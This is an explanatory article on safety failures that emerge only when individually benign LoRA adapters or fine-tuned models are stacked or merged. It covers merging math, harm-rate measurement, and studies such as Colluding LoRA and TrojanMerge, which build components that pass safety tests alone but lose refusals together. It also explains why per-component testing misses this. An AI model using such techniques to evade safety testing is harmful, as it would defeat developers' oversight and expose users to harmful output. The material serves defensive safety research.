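# Harmful behavior that appears only when individually benign adapters or models are combined

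## Adapters, merged models and harm that appears only in combination

Harm appears only in combination when an AI model assembled from parts fails a safety test that each part passes on its own. The parts are usually adapters, which are small trained changes to a model's weights, or whole models that a developer averages into one. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) trained one adapter for a Shakespearean writing style and another for mathematics. A language model still refused harmful requests with either adapter loaded alone, but answered them with both loaded.

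Ding built that pair on purpose. A deliberate case like this is easy to confuse with a merge that is harmful because one of its parents already was, or with parts that nobody tampered with but that happen to interact badly. Telling the three apart requires clear terms and careful measurement.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and merging

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output fits the training examples. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems or conversations in a particular tone. Developers also commonly use fine-tuning to teach a model to recognize and decline harmful requests (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *HarmBench*). Because refusals depend on the weights like any other behavior, a later change to the weights can disrupt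 them, even if it is made for an unrelated purpose. In this section, "base model" means the model after this safety training but before any further changes.

Fine-tuning every weight produces a new file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a compact correction to them. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds to it

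ΔW = (α/r) · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the change. An input x then yields W₀x + (α/r)BAx, which is the base model's result plus a correction. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

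Whole fine-tuned models lend themselves to the same arithmetic. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ₀

An adapter's ΔW is in effect a compressed task vector, τ. Adding τ to the starting model at full strength reproduces the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it shifts behavior in the opposite direction. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector of a model tuned on toxic comments, the share of toxic output from GPT-2 Large fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks produced one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. Combining tasks with so little loss, and without training or data, partly explains why people merge models.

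Merging writes the changes from several components into a single set of weights, while stacking loads several adapters onto one base model at the same time and keeps them as separate files. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing several adapters as an established branch of research. A stack that applies two adapters at full strength gives the same output as a model with both changes added into its weights, W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, so the two practices are mathematically much the same. However, the publisher of a merged model can test it for safety before release, whereas a stack may exist only on the machine of the user who loaded it, in which case only that user can test it.

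There are many recipes for merging, and five recur in the safety experiments. Plain averaging takes the mean of the models' weights, number by number. Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the common starting model:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ sets how much of one component's change goes into the result. Averaging n models is the special case where every λ equals 1/n. Averaging two models therefore halves each change, while stacking two adapters applies both in full. The risk from combining the same two components may differ between the two methods.

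*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a method for handling components that push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES sets the smallest changes to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which drops a random fraction p of the entries in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p) to keep the expected size of the change the same. DARE is usually used to prepare task vectors for one of the other methods.

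SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to another's along an arc instead of a straight line. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the arc avoids shrinkage, because a straight-line mix of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the originals. For nearly parallel weights, the arc and the line hardly differ, and the implementation in *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) uses the line.

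*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) reports that plain averaging can outperform the more elaborate combination of DARE and TIES in some configurations. Since each merging method keeps and discards different parts of a task vector, a safety result for one method may not hold for the others.

All of them depend on the components sharing an ancestor. Song and Zheng explain that the units inside a neural network have no fixed order, so two networks trained from scratch may compute the same function with their weights arranged differently, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from one starting model preserves the arrangement. With whole models, however, the shared ancestor may be the version *before* safety training. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to merge Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models.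 The task vectors then include the safety training, so λ scales it along with everything else. When adapters are stacked on a model that already refuses harmful requests, the safety training is in the base model instead.

### Measuring harm

Researchers measure harm by giving a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it complies with. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 requests. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. A hundred of the text requests come with a supporting passage that makes them more specific. Another hundred are for copyrighted text, so a score for the whole set combines different kinds of wrongdoing.

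The harmful response rate is the fraction of requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers also call it the attack success rate or the harmful score. With hundreds of requests and dozens of model configurations to test, researchers nearly always use an automatic judge, usually a language model, to label each answer as harmful or not.

The measured rate of harmful responses depends heavily on the judge. Ding scored the same answers with LlamaGuard 3, a classifier that checks output for safety violations, and with the classifier that comes with HarmBench. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the HarmBench classifier was trained to approximate human judgments. On HarmBench requests, the unmodified Llama 3 8B, with no adapter loaded, had a harmful response rate of 26.4% by LlamaGuard and 5.6% by the HarmBench classifier.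 For the unmodified Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 25.0% and 3.1%. It would be a mistake to take either judge's rates as the true state of the models' safeguards.

Cruder judges do worse, such as those in some early evaluations that only searched each answer for telltale phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with these judges, changing the maximum answer length could shift the rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also tested a range of classifiers on answers that first refuse and then comply, randomly chosen harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier papers failed on these cases.

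The choice of requests also affects the score. By the HarmBench classifier, all three unmodified models in Ding's main test scored 0.0% on AdvBench and between 3.1% and 11.5% on HarmBench. A component can therefore score zero on AdvBench, the easier set, even if its safeguards have weakened in ways that only HarmBench would detect. With 400 requests, a model whose true rate is 5% will typically score between 3% and 7% by chance, so a difference of one or two percentage points between a component and its base model is weak evidence that their true rates differ.

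A low rate of harmful answers does not always mean that a component is safe. The component may refuse everything or have lost the ability to write coherent sentences. Ding therefore also counted refusals of harmless requests, which stayed below 4% for every model in the main test, with or without adapters.

### What counts as harm only in combination

The definition requires that each component alone has a harmful response rate near the base model's, while the combination's rate is far higher. All of these rates must be measured with the same judge, requests and answer length. If the components are whole models whose common ancestor never had safety training, that ancestor is not a useful baseline, and it makes more sense to compare against the safety-trained models before anyone altered them.

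"Near" and "far" are imprecise, but the measurements above put some limits on them. A rise of one or two points is within the noise, while a rise of ten is too large to be noise, even if the combination then rises by sixty.

A high rate can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The combination may have lost a safeguard, so that it no longer refuses to give a harmful answer that the base model could already have written. The style and mathematics adapters in the opening case are an example. Alternatively, the combination may have gained a harmful capability, so that it can do something that neither component nor the base model could have done, even without safeguards.

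There is some reason to expect that combining small adapters will more often remove safeguards than create new harmful abilities. Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model with little effect on its performance, and they concluded that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the model already had. If so, a pair of small adapters is more likely to disable a model's refusals than to give it expertise in, say, toxicology. This argument is only suggestive. The same paper reports that a merge of an instruction-following model and a mathematics model scored 3.18% higher on a set of school mathematics problems than the mathematics model alone. Combinations can therefore do at least slightly better than their parts, and this could also happen in harmful subjects.

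The harmful response rate alone cannot show whether a combination has made a model more capable of harm, because an answer that any search engine would supply counts the same as one that takes real skill. Mazeika and colleagues chose the requests in HarmBench with this difference in mind, so a good share of them are for things that a person could not simply look up. Even on those requests, a higher rate might only mean that an already capable model has stopped refusing. To show a gain in capability, an experimenter would have to compare the combination with a version of the base model whose refusals have already been removed.

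Several kinds of harmful merge do not meet the definition, and the table lists the three that most often cause confusion. One involves a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular word or a patch in an image.

| Case | Example | Why it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| One component is already harmful | GPT-2 Large, tuned on toxic comments, gave toxic output 57% of the time, against 4.8% before (Ilharco and colleagues) | A test of that component alone finds the harm |
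| A harmless-looking fine-tune weakens refusals by itself | An ordinary coding adapter raised the rate of Llama 3 8B on HarmBench from 5.6% to 16.0% (Ding) | The safeguard is weaker before any second component arrives |
| One component carries a whole backdoor | BadMerging, for image models, and Merge Hijacking, for language models: the attacker plants the backdoor in one model and it survives the merge (both as Li and colleagues describe them) | The hidden behavior is complete in one component, although a tester without the trigger may miss it |

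Ding trained the coding adapter as a benign control, and a developer who published a similar one would have no particular reason to test it on harmful requests. Its own rate is modest but still matters for interpreting the merges. When Ding merged it with the style adapter, the rate was 16.4%, and anyone who measured only that merge might well have blamed the combination. When Ding merged it with the mathematics adapter instead, the rate was 4.3%, slightly below the base model's, and the merged model showed no sign of the coding adapter's weakness. Experiments on this subject therefore have to report a rate for every component as well as for the merged model, or readers cannot tell whether the harm came from an interaction or was inherited from one component.

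Even when all the harm rates are known, it can be unclear whether the individual models count as benign. Li and colleagues altered pairs of models so that the merged model would lose its refusals, and the merges of altered models reached rates between 71.9% and 85.4% on AdvBench. They describe the altered models as individually comparable to the originals. That is fair for Mistral, where one model went from 25.0% to 23.1% and the other from 21.9% to 26.2%. But the altered Llama 2 chat model went from 3.1% to 26.3% before any merge, and its Llama 3 counterpart went from 1.0% to 23.3%. Most of the harm in those two families still appeared only after the merge, but a repository that tested each upload against its original would have had good grounds to reject both chat models.

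## Why adding two safe weight changes can give an unsafe model

Merging and stacking add weight changes together, but the combined effect on behavior may differ from the sum of the separate effects. A network multiplies its input by some weights, passes the result through nonlinear functions and multiplies it by more weights. The effect of changing one weight can therefore depend on whether another has changed too.

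A standard approximation from calculus isolates this dependence. Let f(θ) be a score for one fixed prompt, such as how strongly a model with weights θ leans toward complying with a harmful request. If the base model has weights θ₀ and the two components change them by Δ₁ and Δ₂, then for small changes

f(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + gᵀΔ₁ + gᵀΔ₂ + ½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The gradient g contains the rate at which the score changes with each weight. The Hessian H contains the curvature, which is how each of those rates changes as any weight moves. When only one component is loaded, the score includes only the terms in that component's weight change, Δ₁ or Δ₂. The cross term Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ appears only when both are loaded, so testing each component separately can't measure it, however many prompts the tester uses.

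Plain averaging halves both changes. Because the cross term multiplies them together, averaging divides it by four but only halves gᵀΔ₁ and gᵀΔ₂. Stacking the changes at full strength does not reduce the cross term. Each pair of components adds a cross term, so ten components have 45.

### A shared margin and a pure interaction

Combining two adapters can cause harm that neither causes alone, even if the cross term is zero. Suppose a model has a margin m, which is how strongly it favors refusing a request over complying, and complies with probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), the logistic function. The base model has a margin of 3, and each of two adapters lowers it by 2. The model still favors refusing with either adapter alone, when its margin is 1, but favors complying with both, when its margin is −1. The changes in margin add, but the changes in compliance rate do not, because the logistic curve is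 nearly flat at a margin of 3 and steep around 0.

In the other example, the output is the product of two weights, w₁·w₂, and both start at 0. One component raises w₁ to 1 and the other raises w₂ to 1. The gradient is zero at the starting point, and the cross term accounts for the output's entire increase from 0 to 1.

| Components present | Shared margin | Chance of complying | Output w₁·w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
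| None | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 27% | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 27% | 0 |
| Both | −1 | 73% | 1 |

Products like w₁·w₂ are ordinary in neural networks, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. If one component changes a layer W₁ and the other changes the next layer W₂, then, leaving out the nonlinear functions between them, an input x becomes

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Δ₁x + Δ₂W₁x + Δ₂Δ₁x

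The last product exists only when both changes are present. It would usually be small compared with the others, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it is harmless.

The two examples differ in what testing each adapter alone could detect. In the shared-margin example, each adapter alone raises compliance from 5% to 27%, which would give a tester good reason to reject both. The damage is harder to detect when the base model starts with a larger margin. If that margin is 8 and each adapter removes 4, compliance is 0.03% for the base model, 1.8% with either adapter and 50% with both. In a test of 400 requests, 1.8% is about seven harmful answers, which a reviewer might well accept. A tester who could measure the margin directly would find half of it gone. Loading one adapter at double strength would also expose the problem, because it would remove the full 8 and give the same 50% compliance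 as the pair.

When the output is the product of two weights, using a more sensitive score or increasing the strength of one component reveals nothing, because with w₂ at 0 the output stays at 0 for every value of w₁. The tester has to load both components or examine how the model responds when the other weight changes. Ding mapped the loss of the Colluding LoRA pair over the strengths of both adapters, and this kind of measurement can distinguish these mechanisms.

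The merging method also matters. If the margin is linear in the weights, a plain average of two models has the average of their margins, which cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Averaging the two adapters in the first example gives a margin of 1, the same as either one alone. So if two models both refuse a request but their plain average complies, the margin must be nonlinear in the weights.

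### Measuring an interaction

A tester who has the harmful response rates of the base model (h₀), each component (h₁ and h₂) and the combination (h₁₂) can calculate the interaction as

h₁₂ − h₁ − h₂ + h₀

This is the combination's rate minus the rate predicted by adding each component's separate effect to the base rate. The same calculation on the score f in the expansion above leaves only the term Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂.

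The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In the shared-margin example, the interaction in rates is 73 − 27 − 27 + 5, or 24 percentage points. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing, the four values are 1, −1, −1 and −3, and the interaction is exactly zero. Both results are correct, because the combination produces more harmful answers than the separate effects would suggest, even though each adapter shifts the margin by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

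Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the base model complies with 1% of requests, each component with 5% and the combination with 15%. Adding the two effects as rates predicts 9%, so the interaction is positive. Adding them in log-odds predicts about 22%, so the interaction is negative. A claim that two components "interact" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

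Both scales have problems. Rates cannot exceed 100%, so two components that each raise compliance from 0% to 60% will have a negative interaction whatever happens inside the model. Log-odds are infinite at 0%, the rate that Ding's unmodified models had on AdvBench. Statisticians often avoid this by adding 0.5 to the counts of harmful and harmless answers, but going from zero to one harmful answer in 520 requests then changes the log-odds by about 1.1, more than half of each adapter's effect in the toy example. The interaction also combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 400 independently drawn requests per rate, the 24-point interaction above would have a standard error of about four points.

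The combination's own rate of harmful behavior matters more for a release decision than the interaction on either scale. The interaction helps explain a bad result. An interaction that is large in rates but near zero in log-odds suggests that the components weakened the same safeguard, while one that is large on both scales suggests something closer to the product of two weights.

### Extra products from averaging LoRA factors

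Some adapter software introduces further cross terms before the network processes any input. Software that combines two LoRA adapters can add their products BA, or it can add the factors B and A separately and multiply afterwards. The results differ:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products appear in neither adapter. Roughly, A picks out features of a layer's input and B writes a change into its output, so B₁A₂ writes the first adapter's kind of change in response to the second adapter's kind of input. If the matrices were single numbers, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and A₂ = 3, adding the products would give 5, while adding the factors first and then multiplying would give 12.

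Adding the factors is the default in Adapters, an open-source library. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, a page of the library's documentation, cautions that B and A depend strongly on each other and describes three options:

- `linear`, which AdapterHub lists as the default, multiplies every A and every B by its adapter's weight and sums the two sets separately. With two adapters at weight ½, each adapter's own change ends up at a quarter of its strength, alongside the two extra products, also at a quarter.
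- `lora_linear_only_negate_b` also sums the factors separately, but applies a minus sign only to B. Under `linear`, a negative weight flips both factors and the two signs cancel, so an attempt to subtract an adapter adds it.
- `lora_delta_w_svd` adds the full changes and then compresses the sum back into two factors. This avoids the extra products, although the compression can discard part of the sum.

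PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, offers a similar choice. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* says the `svd` option works on the product BA instead of the individual matrices, which implies that `linear` works on the individual matrices. The `ties` option builds on `linear`, and `ties_svd` builds on `svd`. However, Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT*, the documentation of a framework that calls PEFT's merging function, describes `linear` as a weighted sum of the "LoRA weight deltas". That would mean the products, so a user relying on this description would expect no extra terms. Comparing the merged matrix with B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ would show whether a given version adds them.

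These products would change the model even if its behavior were linear in its weights. Stacking two adapters therefore produces a different model from merging them factor by factor, and a safety test of one model does not cover the other.

### Why small updates often act independently

Merging often works well, which would be rare if cross terms were usually large. Ilharco and colleagues kept nearly all of the accuracy of two image classifiers after adding their task vectors. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) added eight task vectors to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In the largest of three versions, average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 64.4% to 85.1%, which is 88.8% of what the separately fine-tuned models achieved. The smallest version reached 76.5% of the accuracy of its fine-tuned counterparts. The eight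 task vectors clearly interfered with each other, but far less than one might expect from adding millions of independently trained numbers.

Near-linearity, the simplest explanation, cannot be the whole one. If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that the network was almost linear in them, neither H nor the cross term would matter much. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation, which keeps g and discards the curvature. Accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 71.4% to 57.1% in the smallest version and from 85.1% to 75.2% in the largest, so curvature contributed to the merged models' accuracy.

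They proposed weight disentanglement instead, which means that each task vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task. For task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, added at strengths α₁ to αₙ, the condition is

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) if the input x belongs to task t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

The model's output can be nonlinear in the weights within each task, as long as each task's weight change does not affect the output on the other tasks' inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that CLIP came close to this for small weight changes, and that the property arises in pretraining, since networks with random weights lack it.

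If weight disentanglement held exactly, a model with both adapters would refuse any harmful request that the base model refuses, because such requests belong to neither the Shakespearean writing task nor the mathematics task and the second line would apply. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement by drawing inputs from the two tasks and counting how often the merged model's prediction differed from that of the model tuned for the task. This tests only the first line, so a low error does not show that the merged model keeps the base model's refusals. The error also grew once the strengths exceeded 1. And some harmful requests do fall within an ordinary task, as when a user asks a chemistry model about toxic compounds, so the second line does not cover them.

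Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a related regularity in the activations of models fine-tuned from the same starting model on different tasks. When they interpolated the weights of two such models, the resulting model's activations at each layer were close to the same interpolation of the two models' activations. This held for several image models and for T5, a text model. It became stronger with more pretraining, while the similarity of the two tasks made little difference. If the same were exactly true of the refusal margin, the average of two models that refuse a request would refuse it too.

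Zhou and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a score can depart from linearity. For a halfway merge of models θ₁ and θ₂, the departure is at most

(λ/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

plus terms of third order in the distances from the starting weights, where λ here stands for the largest curvature at those weights and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models. Song and Zheng give a bound of the same form for the loss of an averaged model. Both formulas explain why a shared starting point helps so much, since it keeps the distance small. They also allow more interaction as the distance grows, and task vectors differ in size from one fine-tune to another.

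This support is weaker for stacking than for averaging. Zhou and colleagues observed a linearity under which a model with two task vectors added at strength λ behaves like the average of two models that each carry one task vector at strength 2λ. They checked this at λ = 0.4, where each single-vector model has a strength of 0.8. Stacking two adapters at full strength corresponds to averaging two models that each carry one adapter at double strength, which is well outside the range where CLIP was most nearly disentangled. Testing each adapter only at its normal strength therefore leaves out the models that this argument relies on. Zhou and colleagues left a thorough study of large language models to future work.

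### What theories of merging leave open for refusals

*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) and *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) give sharper bounds on how much merging raises a task's loss. Both expand each task's loss around the model tuned for that task. Training brings the loss close to a minimum there, so the gradient is near zero and curvature accounts for most of the increase. For a perfectly quadratic loss, the first paper gives the exact increase as half of a term that combines the loss's curvature along the other updates, their alignment with the task's own update, and how much merging shrinks that update.

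This picture fits refusals less well. Someone who trains a mathematics adapter minimizes the loss on mathematics and usually ignores the loss on refusing harmful requests. The gradient of the refusal loss therefore need not be near zero, and this remaining gradient erodes the margin in the first toy example. The average loss over ordinary data can also barely change when a model stops refusing harmful requests altogether. If one input in a thousand is a harmful request and the loss on each of these rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.005.

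*AdaRank* (2025), a paper on a merging method, splits task vectors into simpler parts and expands the loss when two parts are added, with the Hessian cross term representing their interaction. In its measurements, the first-order term dominated the overall change in loss, which is some evidence that ordinary updates mostly act separately. But this result concerns task loss, and refusals can fail even without an interaction, because two first-order effects are enough to use up a shared margin.

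Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, proved that two tasks are disentangled, meaning that adding one task vector does not affect the other task, if the tasks rely on separate internal features of the network and the network is linear in its weights near θ₀. They acknowledge that the separation rarely holds in practice and that shared features break the guarantee. For refusals, the linearity assumption is just as important, because it sets the cross term to zero by assumption. The theorem therefore does not cover pure interactions between the task vectors, only the direct effect of one task vector on the other task's inputs, which a developer could in principle find by testing that one component on those inputs.

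Liu and colleagues also propose a method that trains updates to have an orthogonal internal structure so that they interfere less when added. It consistently improved the accuracy of merged models in their experiments. But orthogonality is not evidence of safety. In the product example, one component moves only w₁ and the other moves only w₂, so they are orthogonal, and the cross term is still 1. Two orthogonal changes can also reduce the same margin if each has a component along the gradient.

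In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law, one with safety examples and one without. They then calculated the weight change that would turn each unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart, and found that these changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions from one field to the next. They started with models that had no safety training, so their result is about how adapters gain refusals, not how they erode an existing safeguard. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a single direction in the weights controls refusal for every adapter, and a developer who monitored only one direction could miss damage along another.

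Measures of disagreement between adapters can miss the harm done when adapters change a model in the same way. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference as the variance between task vectors, and notes that identical vectors have zero interference whatever their common change does to the model. Two adapters that reduce the refusal margin in exactly the same way would therefore have zero interference, the best possible score, even though adding both doubles the damage.

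### Formal results on composing safety

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem with the same structure as the product of two weights. Spera models an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities together produce others. A set is safe if no sequence of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. Suppose that a single rule produces the forbidden capability when capabilities u₁ and u₂ are both present. A system with only one of them is safe, but a system with both is not. This failure requires a rule with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had just one, the combined system could reach only capabilities that one of its parts could already reach.

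Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. The theorem is useful because it cleanly refutes the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are. Spera found rules with several prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used multiple tools. Such rules are therefore common among tools, but they are not necessarily harmful, and the figure doesn't cover weight changes.

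Weight changes also violate the assumption in Spera's model that adding a capability never takes another away, which implies that every part of a safe system is safe. A merge of adapters can be safer than one of its parts, as Ding's merge of the coding and mathematics adapters was. A safe merge therefore doesn't prove that its components are safe, and anyone who removes a component from a tested merge has to test again.

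Testing every pair is not enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports experiments that tested updates to the software around a model in an AI agent, running all eight combinations of each set of three updates, from none to all three. The experimenters counted a failure only if the agent violated safety with all three updates but behaved acceptably in the other seven cases. They found such failures on two agent benchmarks. These were software updates, not weight changes, but the expansion of f also has third-order terms, which involve three components at once. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 tests, compared with 45 for the pairs alone.

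It does not follow that testing components is futile. For any twice-differentiable margin, the interaction between two components is at most

K·‖Δ₁‖·‖Δ₂‖

where K is the largest curvature anywhere in the region of weights between the base model, the two components and the combination. If the base margin is 3, each component removes 1 and this bound is below 1, the combination must still refuse. A publisher could then certify each component from its own margin loss and size, given a value of K for the base model that holds over a large enough region. The difficulty is in finding K. It would have to hold for every harmful request and for every direction in which someone might later change billions of weights, and a worst case that broad is likely to be so large that few useful adapters would qualify.

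## Experiments that build language-model components to lose refusals only together

Two preprints from 2026 show that harmful combinations can be made from safe parts, a possibility left open by a bound too strict for most useful adapters. In March, Ding made small adapters for models that already refuse harmful requests. In April, Li and colleagues altered whole fine-tuned models with a method they call TrojanMerge. In both cases the combination lost most of its refusals, though the preprints differ considerably in how safe the components were beforehand.

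### Colluding LoRA

Ding tested three openly available models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Ding added the Shakespearean style adapter and the mathematics adapter from the opening example to each model, first one at a time and then together at full strength. Each adapter was less than 0.5% of the size of the model it modified.

With either adapter alone, no model gave an answer to the AdvBench test requests that LlamaGuard 3 or the HarmBench classifier rated harmful. With both loaded, LlamaGuard 3 rated 98.2% of the answers harmful for Gemma, 100% for Qwen and 98.2% for Llama, while the HarmBench classifier rated 80.4%, 91.1% and 83.9% harmful.

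An AdvBench rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% if the test set had 56 requests. Every AdvBench rate in the preprint is a multiple of 1/56, which suggests a test set of that size or a small multiple of it. Ding had also used the rest of AdvBench to make the adapters. HarmBench was not used for this, so it is the better test of whether refusals had broken down in general. The table gives the HarmBench rates, with LlamaGuard's figure first and the HarmBench classifier's second.

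| Model | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.0% / 3.1% | 25.3% / 4.6% | 17.6% / 1.5% | 90.4% / 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5% / 11.5% | 34.6% / 10.5% | 19.8% / 4.0% | 95.3% / 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4% / 5.6% | 16.0% / 0.9% | 21.6% / 1.6% | 90.4% / 60.5% |

The two judges' scores differ most for Gemma with both adapters, by almost 43 points. One possible reason is that a model this small often fails at the task even when it doesn't refuse. A judge that detects unsafe content could flag such an answer, while one that checks whether the answer fulfills the request would not. If so, the lower score better reflects practical harm, and the higher score better reflects the loss of refusals. The rise is large under both judges, at 65 points with LlamaGuard and 45 with the HarmBench classifier.

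Of the twelve rates for single adapters, nine are below the rate of the unmodified model, and the largest increase is 3.1 points. A reviewer who compared each adapter with its base model would therefore have recorded an improvement in safety in most cases.

This makes the interaction larger than the rise. For Llama 3, by the HarmBench classifier, adding the two separate effects to the base rate gives a predicted rate of 0.9 + 1.6 − 5.6, or −3.1%, which is impossible. The measured rate was 60.5%, so the interaction is 63.6 points. It is 65.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for Gemma.

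The gap remains on the log-odds scale, where the separate effects predict a rate of about 0.25% for Llama, 3.6% for Qwen and 2.2% for Gemma. The log-odds figures are rough, because a rate of 0.9% is based on only a few harmful answers, but no reasonable error in them would close a gap this large. These pairs therefore behave much more like the product of two weights than like the shared margin.

### What the pair kept and what it lost

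Ding used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check whether the models still worked with both adapters loaded. Gemma's score went from 57.57 to 56.78, Qwen's from 73.42 to 74.23 and Llama's from 67.76 to 67.40. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also stayed close to its original value or improved slightly.

The adapters also helped somewhat with their advertised purposes. On Llama 3, the style adapter cut perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the mathematics adapter cut it on worked school problems from 3.49 to 2.03. Used together, the adapters kept most of both gains. Lower perplexity on worked solutions does not show that the model solves more problems, but Ding aimed only to make adapters that look worth downloading, not to compete with the best of their kind.

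Unchanged general ability suggests that the pair removed a safeguard and did not add expertise. Another result supports this. Ding also made a single adapter that openly removes refusals, and Llama 3 scored 52.5% with it on the same test, compared with 60.5% for the pair. Llama 3 with this adapter is close to a base model that has already stopped refusing, which is the baseline needed to show a new capability. The eight-point difference could as easily come from a more thorough removal of refusals as from a new skill.

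Splitting the effect across more adapters changed little after the first split:

| Adapters in the set | Average rate of each alone | Rate with the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 65.1% |

All of these rates are for Llama 3, whose rate without adapters was 5.6%. The difference between one adapter and two is larger than chance would explain, and with two the harmful behavior appeared only when they were combined. The differences among two, three and four adapters are within what chance could produce with a few hundred requests. Sets of three or four can be harder for a tester to detect, since checking every pair in a collection might not reveal a set that needs a third member, but a user is also less likely to load every adapter in a larger set. Ding reports no rates for the pairs inside these larger sets, so it is unclear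 whether two of the three adapters would already have been enough.

### How refusal and compliance change with adapter strength

To see how the change sets in, Ding varied the strengths s₁ and s₂ of the two adapters,

W(s₁, s₂) = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

and computed two losses over the resulting grid, using harmful requests. The compliance loss is low where the model finds the harmful answer likely. The refusal loss is low where the model finds a refusal likely. A safe model therefore has a high compliance loss and a low refusal loss, as the base model did.

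The compliance loss fell gradually to an intermediate level from the base model to either adapter alone, then dropped steeply near the point where both adapters were at full strength. The refusal loss stayed near its base-model level with one adapter and rose only when both were present.

The surface therefore partly reflects each mechanism from the previous section. Each adapter alone makes the harmful answer somewhat more likely, which partly resembles the erosion of a shared margin. Refusal behaves like the product of two weights, changing only when both adapters are present. The model keeps refusing as long as refusal remains the more likely response, so a count of harmful answers does not show the partial shift toward compliance.

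Someone who measured the probability of the harmful answer, and not only whether the model gave it, might have noticed that shift in a single adapter. But the shift might not have looked suspicious, because a middling compliance loss could be common among harmless fine-tunes. Ding mapped the colluding pair but not a pair of ordinary adapters, and the benign coding adapter raised the harmful response rate on its own.

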